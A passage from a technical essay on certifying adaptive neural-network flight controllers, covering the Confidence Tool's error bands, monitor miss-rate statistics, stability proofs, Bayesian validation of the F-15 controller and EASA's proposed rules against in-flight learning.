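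The two simulation papers and Jacklin's slides do not give false-alarm or missed-failure rates for the Confidence Tool. They also do not specify how wide the band must be before a pilot should stop trusting the network, and the rates are undefined without such a threshold. In Gupta and Schumann's three runs, a threshold could have separated the healthy aircraft from the damaged ones. But the band also widened after the healthy aircraft received a command, and a more aggressive command might have pushed the band past that threshold.

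The band widened after all three simulated failures in the two papers. This shows that the software worked with the controller and that its output changed in the expected direction, but it is little evidence of how often the tool would miss a failure. A monitor that missed 60% of failures would still detect three out of three about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, engineers would need to test 299 failures, drawn at random from the kinds that matter, without a miss. The three failures in these papers were chosen for a demonstration.

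The same papers and slides do not report calibration either. A simulator is a good place to measure it because engineers know exactly how the simulated aircraft has changed, so they can work out the right correction and count how often the band contains it. In 400 independent tests, a calibrated 95% band should contain the right value 380 times, give or take 9. The tests would have to come from many runs, because samples a fraction of a second apart are not independent.

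Engineers would also need to score the seconds after a failure separately. A band that missed the right value for the 3 seconds after a control surface jammed, but contained it for the other 57 seconds of a one-minute flight, would still score 95%.

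## What an error band can add to a safety case

In a safety case, developers identify every hazard their system could create, explain how they control each one, and set out how they will keep those controls working. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, suggested that developers of adaptive flight controllers might add such a document to the usual certification paperwork. The nuclear industry in Europe and the offshore oil industry in Australia already used safety cases. He also warned that developers can follow every good practice and still build an unsafe system, a weakness he said the existing certification process shares.

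### The certification gap

The existing process was based on DO-178B, a 1992 standard for airborne software from RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed other routes in principle but had not defined any, so developers treated the standard's guidance as requirements.

Jacklin broke the standard into 25 tasks and judged that six were harder for adaptive software: setting performance requirements, deriving the detailed requirements from them, planning verification, writing test cases, collecting data over the software's life cycle, and planning the certification itself. Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every guideline. Jacklin agreed that a company could write all the documents, but the standard has no measure of whether a test plan for a learning system is good enough. The FAA and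 an engineering representative have to judge that, and they had no certified adaptive controller to compare a new one with.

Learning also conflicts with a basic condition of certification. Software must behave in service as it did during testing, as Jacklin and colleagues wrote in 2005. Jacklin saw only two ways to resolve this conflict. Developers could reduce the demands on the controller so that its tests could be more specific, or they could add tools that continuously assess it in flight.

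Jacklin thought an adaptive controller might fall into a less demanding safety category if the pilot had to switch it on. His example was a Garmin autopilot in Cirrus aircraft, certified as a pilot's tool, with a button that levels the wings from as much as 75 degrees of roll. The F-15 network was meant for damage that nobody had listed. Developers could ask less of such a controller by limiting the damage it must handle, but the more precisely they do so, the closer they come to a problem that gain scheduling could solve.

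The Confidence Tool was Jacklin's first example of a tool for continuous assessment.

### What each use of the tool assumes

Jacklin and colleagues had proposed two uses for the tool besides testing a network before deployment and monitoring it in flight. The controller could stop or start learning based on the tool's output. With modification, the tool could guarantee a maximum network error for certification.

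Before deployment, engineers can work out the right correction in a simulator and measure the network's error directly, so they have little need to estimate it. The band may be more useful for choosing the next test. In the textbook calculation, it is widest for inputs unlike those the network has learned from, so a manoeuvre that produces a wide band is worth simulating. The results are evidence about real flights only if the simulated failures resemble those that occur in service, so a narrow band in 500 simulated jams is weak evidence about an aircraft that has lost a wingtip.

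In flight, a warning is useful only if the pilot or another program can act on it in time. The simplest response is to switch the network off and fly with the conventional controller. That was a reasonable fallback on the F-15, where one pilot mostly preferred the damaged aircraft without the network. But a network is most needed when the conventional controller can't control the aircraft well enough, and then a pilot who gets a warning has no good alternative.

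A stop signal could work in two opposite ways. The controller might stop learning when the band is narrow, because the network seems to have converged and further learning would only fit sensor noise. But a large amount of data can also narrow the band around a wrong answer, so a narrow band does not guarantee that the weights are right. Alternatively, the controller might stop when the band is wide, because the network seems unreliable. In the simulations, however, the band widened just after a failure, when the aircraft most needed the network to learn. Stopping then is safe only if the pilot can control the aircraft with the current weights or without the network.

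Restarting is also a problem if the software keeps adding samples to the matrix A while the weights are frozen, because the band narrows even though the network hasn't learned from those samples.

The proposed guarantee of a maximum error needs the strongest assumption. A 95% band misses 5% of cases by design, so the obvious modification is to widen it. If the errors follow a normal distribution exactly, a band of ±6.11 standard deviations misses only one case in a billion and is just 3.1 times as wide as the 95% band. But if they follow a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, large errors are more common, and the wider band misses about one case in 1,900. Very few test results would fall that far out, so engineers would be relying on a part of the distribution they had barely tested.

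A hard limit on the network's commands, like the floating limiter on the F-15, holds regardless of how the errors are distributed, but it does not limit the errors themselves.

### What a stability proof adds

A Lyapunov proof can cover all future times, which an error band cannot. A simple example shows how. Let x be the aircraft's deviation from the desired rotation rate. The damaged aircraft amplifies the deviation at an unknown rate a, and the controller opposes it with a gain k that it learns:

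dx/dt = ax − kx

dk/dt = γx²

The constant γ is the adaptation gain. Now define an "energy" that combines the deviation with the error in the learned gain:

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2γ)

Substituting the two equations into the derivative of V gives dV/dt = −x², so the energy falls whenever there is a deviation, and x eventually returns to zero whatever the value of a. Engineers can prove this without knowing what the damage has done to the aircraft.

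They cannot tell from the proof how far the aircraft will deviate before it settles. If k starts at zero and x at x₀, the equations give a peak deviation of √(x₀² + a²/γ). With x₀ = 1 degree per second and γ = 1, the peak is 3.2 degrees per second for a = 3 and 10 for a = 10. Raising γ to 100 would cut the peak for a = 10 to 1.4, but the equations leave out the signal delays and limits on control-surface movement that make fast learning risky on a real aircraft.

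Jacklin's criticism concerned the standard proof for a linear system, dx/dt = Ax, where x is now a list of quantities and A is a matrix that describes the aircraft (not the matrix in the Confidence Tool). Engineers set V = xᵀPx, choose a positive-definite matrix Q, and look for a suitable matrix P that satisfies AᵀP + PA = −Q. This requires knowing A, so the proof no longer applies if damage changes A. Proofs for adaptive controllers can allow for unknown values, as the example does, but they still assume the form of the equations.

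Jacklin also doubted that certification officials would give much credit to a proof that only control specialists could follow. He wanted a measure of how far a system is from instability, which such proofs do not provide. Engineers at Dryden had measured this distance in flight for the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle. They added small movements to the elevator and rudder commands at chosen frequencies and calculated the stability margins from the vehicle's response. The results agreed well with simulation. Measuring an adaptive controller this way is harder because its gains may change during the measurement, though Jacklin thought the method might work while the controller is steady.

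These measurements would add evidence that the Confidence Tool doesn't provide. The tool's error band describes only the network's output, but an oscillation can arise from the whole loop of network, flight computer, control surfaces and pilot, so a network with a narrow band could still be part of an unstable loop.

### How rarely the monitor may miss

According to Jacklin, certification authorities often want failure rates below 10⁻⁹, either for a single system without backups or for several redundant systems together. He gave no unit, but such rates are usually per flight hour.

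As an illustration, suppose a network makes dangerous errors at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. If every alarm leads to a safe recovery, an accident happens only when the monitor misses an error:

accident rate = 10⁻⁵ × miss rate

To reach 10⁻⁹, the monitor may miss at most 1 error in 10,000. A monitor with exactly that miss rate has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of getting through n independent failure trials without a miss, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. Engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the monitor meets this limit. If it missed one, they would need about 47,000 in total.

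A computer could run 30,000 trials, which at 20 seconds each amount to 167 hours of simulated flight. Making them representative is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of the failures that will occur in service. Developers who want certification credit for simulation must also prove that the simulator is realistic enough.

The other numbers need evidence too. To establish the rate of 10⁻⁵ from operating experience alone, with the same confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 flight hours without a dangerous error. The assumption that every alarm leads to a recovery is also optimistic. If one recovery in 100 fails because the alarm comes late or the pilot responds wrongly, the accident rate is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times the target and would barely fall with a better monitor.

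Adding a second monitor may not be enough to reach 1 in 10,000, because both monitors may miss the same errors. Two monitors that each miss 1 error in 100 would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their misses were independent. But if half of the errors that one misses also escape the other, the pair misses 1 in 200. Some overlap seems likely on the F-15, where the monitors depended on much of the same flight data.

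Jacklin and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2005, when they wrote that nobody knows how much confidence to place in N tools and methods as opposed to one. They borrowed the warning from Heimdahl, who had been writing about N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that they will not make the same mistakes.

Duplicating the controller itself is also difficult. The preferred approach under DO-178B is to use two systems that reach the same answer by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. Two learning controllers could both bring the aircraft safely to the same state by different routes, so their outputs would differ along the way even if neither was faulty.

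### From error bands to safe regions

Later NASA research used Bayesian statistics to study the controller before flight. In *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, He, Lee and Davies (2012) varied settings such as the stick gains and the network's learning rates in an early prototype simulator of the second-generation F-15 controller. Every run began at the same altitude and speed and used the same pilot commands: full deflection one way in all three axes for a second, full deflection the other way for a second, then back to neutral. Runs lasted up to 20 seconds but ended early if the aircraft became unstable, as it did in 569 of the 967 runs. The prototype was therefore much less reliable than a flight-ready controller would have to be.

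To predict the outcome for settings that nobody had simulated, He and her colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a probability distribution for the output at every setting. A good model of this kind has no uncertainty at settings already tested and more uncertainty further from them. They noted that ordinary neural-network regression usually allows for too little uncertainty between tested points. Because a small change in settings could make a stable run unstable, they used a version of the Gaussian process that divides the settings into regions and fits a separate model to each.

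They fitted the model to 867 runs and tested it on the other 100. It missed 3 of the 62 failures and wrongly predicted failure in 8 of the 38 successful runs. A model fitted only to failures predicted the time of failure with an average error of about a third of a second. Misses and false alarms can be counted in this test, unlike in the published simulations of the Confidence Tool. But with only 62 failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence, far above the 1 in 10,000 in the example. Schumann and colleagues also cited Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper on the infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical software to support their view that random testing alone would take too many runs to be practical.

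*A framework for the analysis of adaptive systems using bayesian statistics* (2020), by Yuning He and Johann Schumann, describes a way to find the boundary between safe and unsafe regions with as few test cases as possible, again using the F-15 controller as its example. The software uses the results so far to choose the next test, a method called active learning. Suppose a controller is stable below some unknown learning rate between 0 and 1. Locating that limit to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 evenly spaced tests, but only 10 if each test halves the remaining interval. The real problem has many settings and irregular boundaries. The framework represents these boundaries as simple geometric shapes that a designer can understand.

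This work fits Jacklin's first route, because developers who know where the safe region ends can restrict the controller to that region. However, the boundary is only as reliable as the simulator, and an in-flight monitor would still have to detect when the aircraft had left the simulated conditions.

Besides their monitoring work on the runway-tracking system, Schumann and He wrote *A Framework for Software Health Management using Bayesian Statistics* (2020). Software health management means detecting and diagnosing software faults during operation.

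### Current rules on learning in flight

In *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, Nguyen (2018) pointed out that DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, still does not address adaptive controllers and that no such controller had been certified for commercial airspace. Nguyen, who led a control research group at Ames, repeated Jacklin's list of gaps and cited Gupta and Schumann's 2004 paper under the gap in monitoring tools. In his view, the difficulty is knowing what to monitor and how to draw meaningful conclusions from it.

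Konatala, Müller and colleagues reported in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (2024) that the FAA had still not certified an adaptive controller. They had flown a controller that learned during flight on a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet, and streamed data to a computer so that engineers could monitor the controller's condition. They tested whether it adapted when the pilots changed the aircraft's configuration, for example by lowering the flaps or landing gear, but did not verify its tolerance of engine failure or its handling qualities.

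The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a much more explicit position in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers would instead retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process. EASA also plans to initially limit how safety-critical an AI system may be.

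A controller like the F-15's would fail on both counts, because it learns in flight and helps keep a damaged aircraft under control. Adding the Confidence Tool would not make it acceptable, since under the proposal permitted systems must have monitoring, but monitoring cannot replace fixed weights.

These rules are not final. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026, that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of further technical guidance covering reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. The draft's coverage of reinforcement learning does not by itself reverse the position on online learning, because reinforcement learning does not have to take place in flight.

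The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are also preparing ED-324, a process standard for aviation products that contain AI. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) lists a 2025 consultation draft, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives a target date of December 2026.

The European proposal accommodates the Confidence Tool better than the controller it was built for. Jacklin noted that the tool's statistical model was developed for networks trained in advance and only later extended to online learning. When the network is fixed, so is the matrix A, and only an unfamiliar input can widen the band. This would help developers address how a system behaves outside its intended operating conditions, which is one of the problems EASA wants them to address.

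In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also suggested asking developers how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. Engineers could record the error band on every flight and later compare it with an estimate of the right correction. Every aircraft would carry the same weights until the next update, so engineers could combine results from the whole fleet to check the calibration of a single network.
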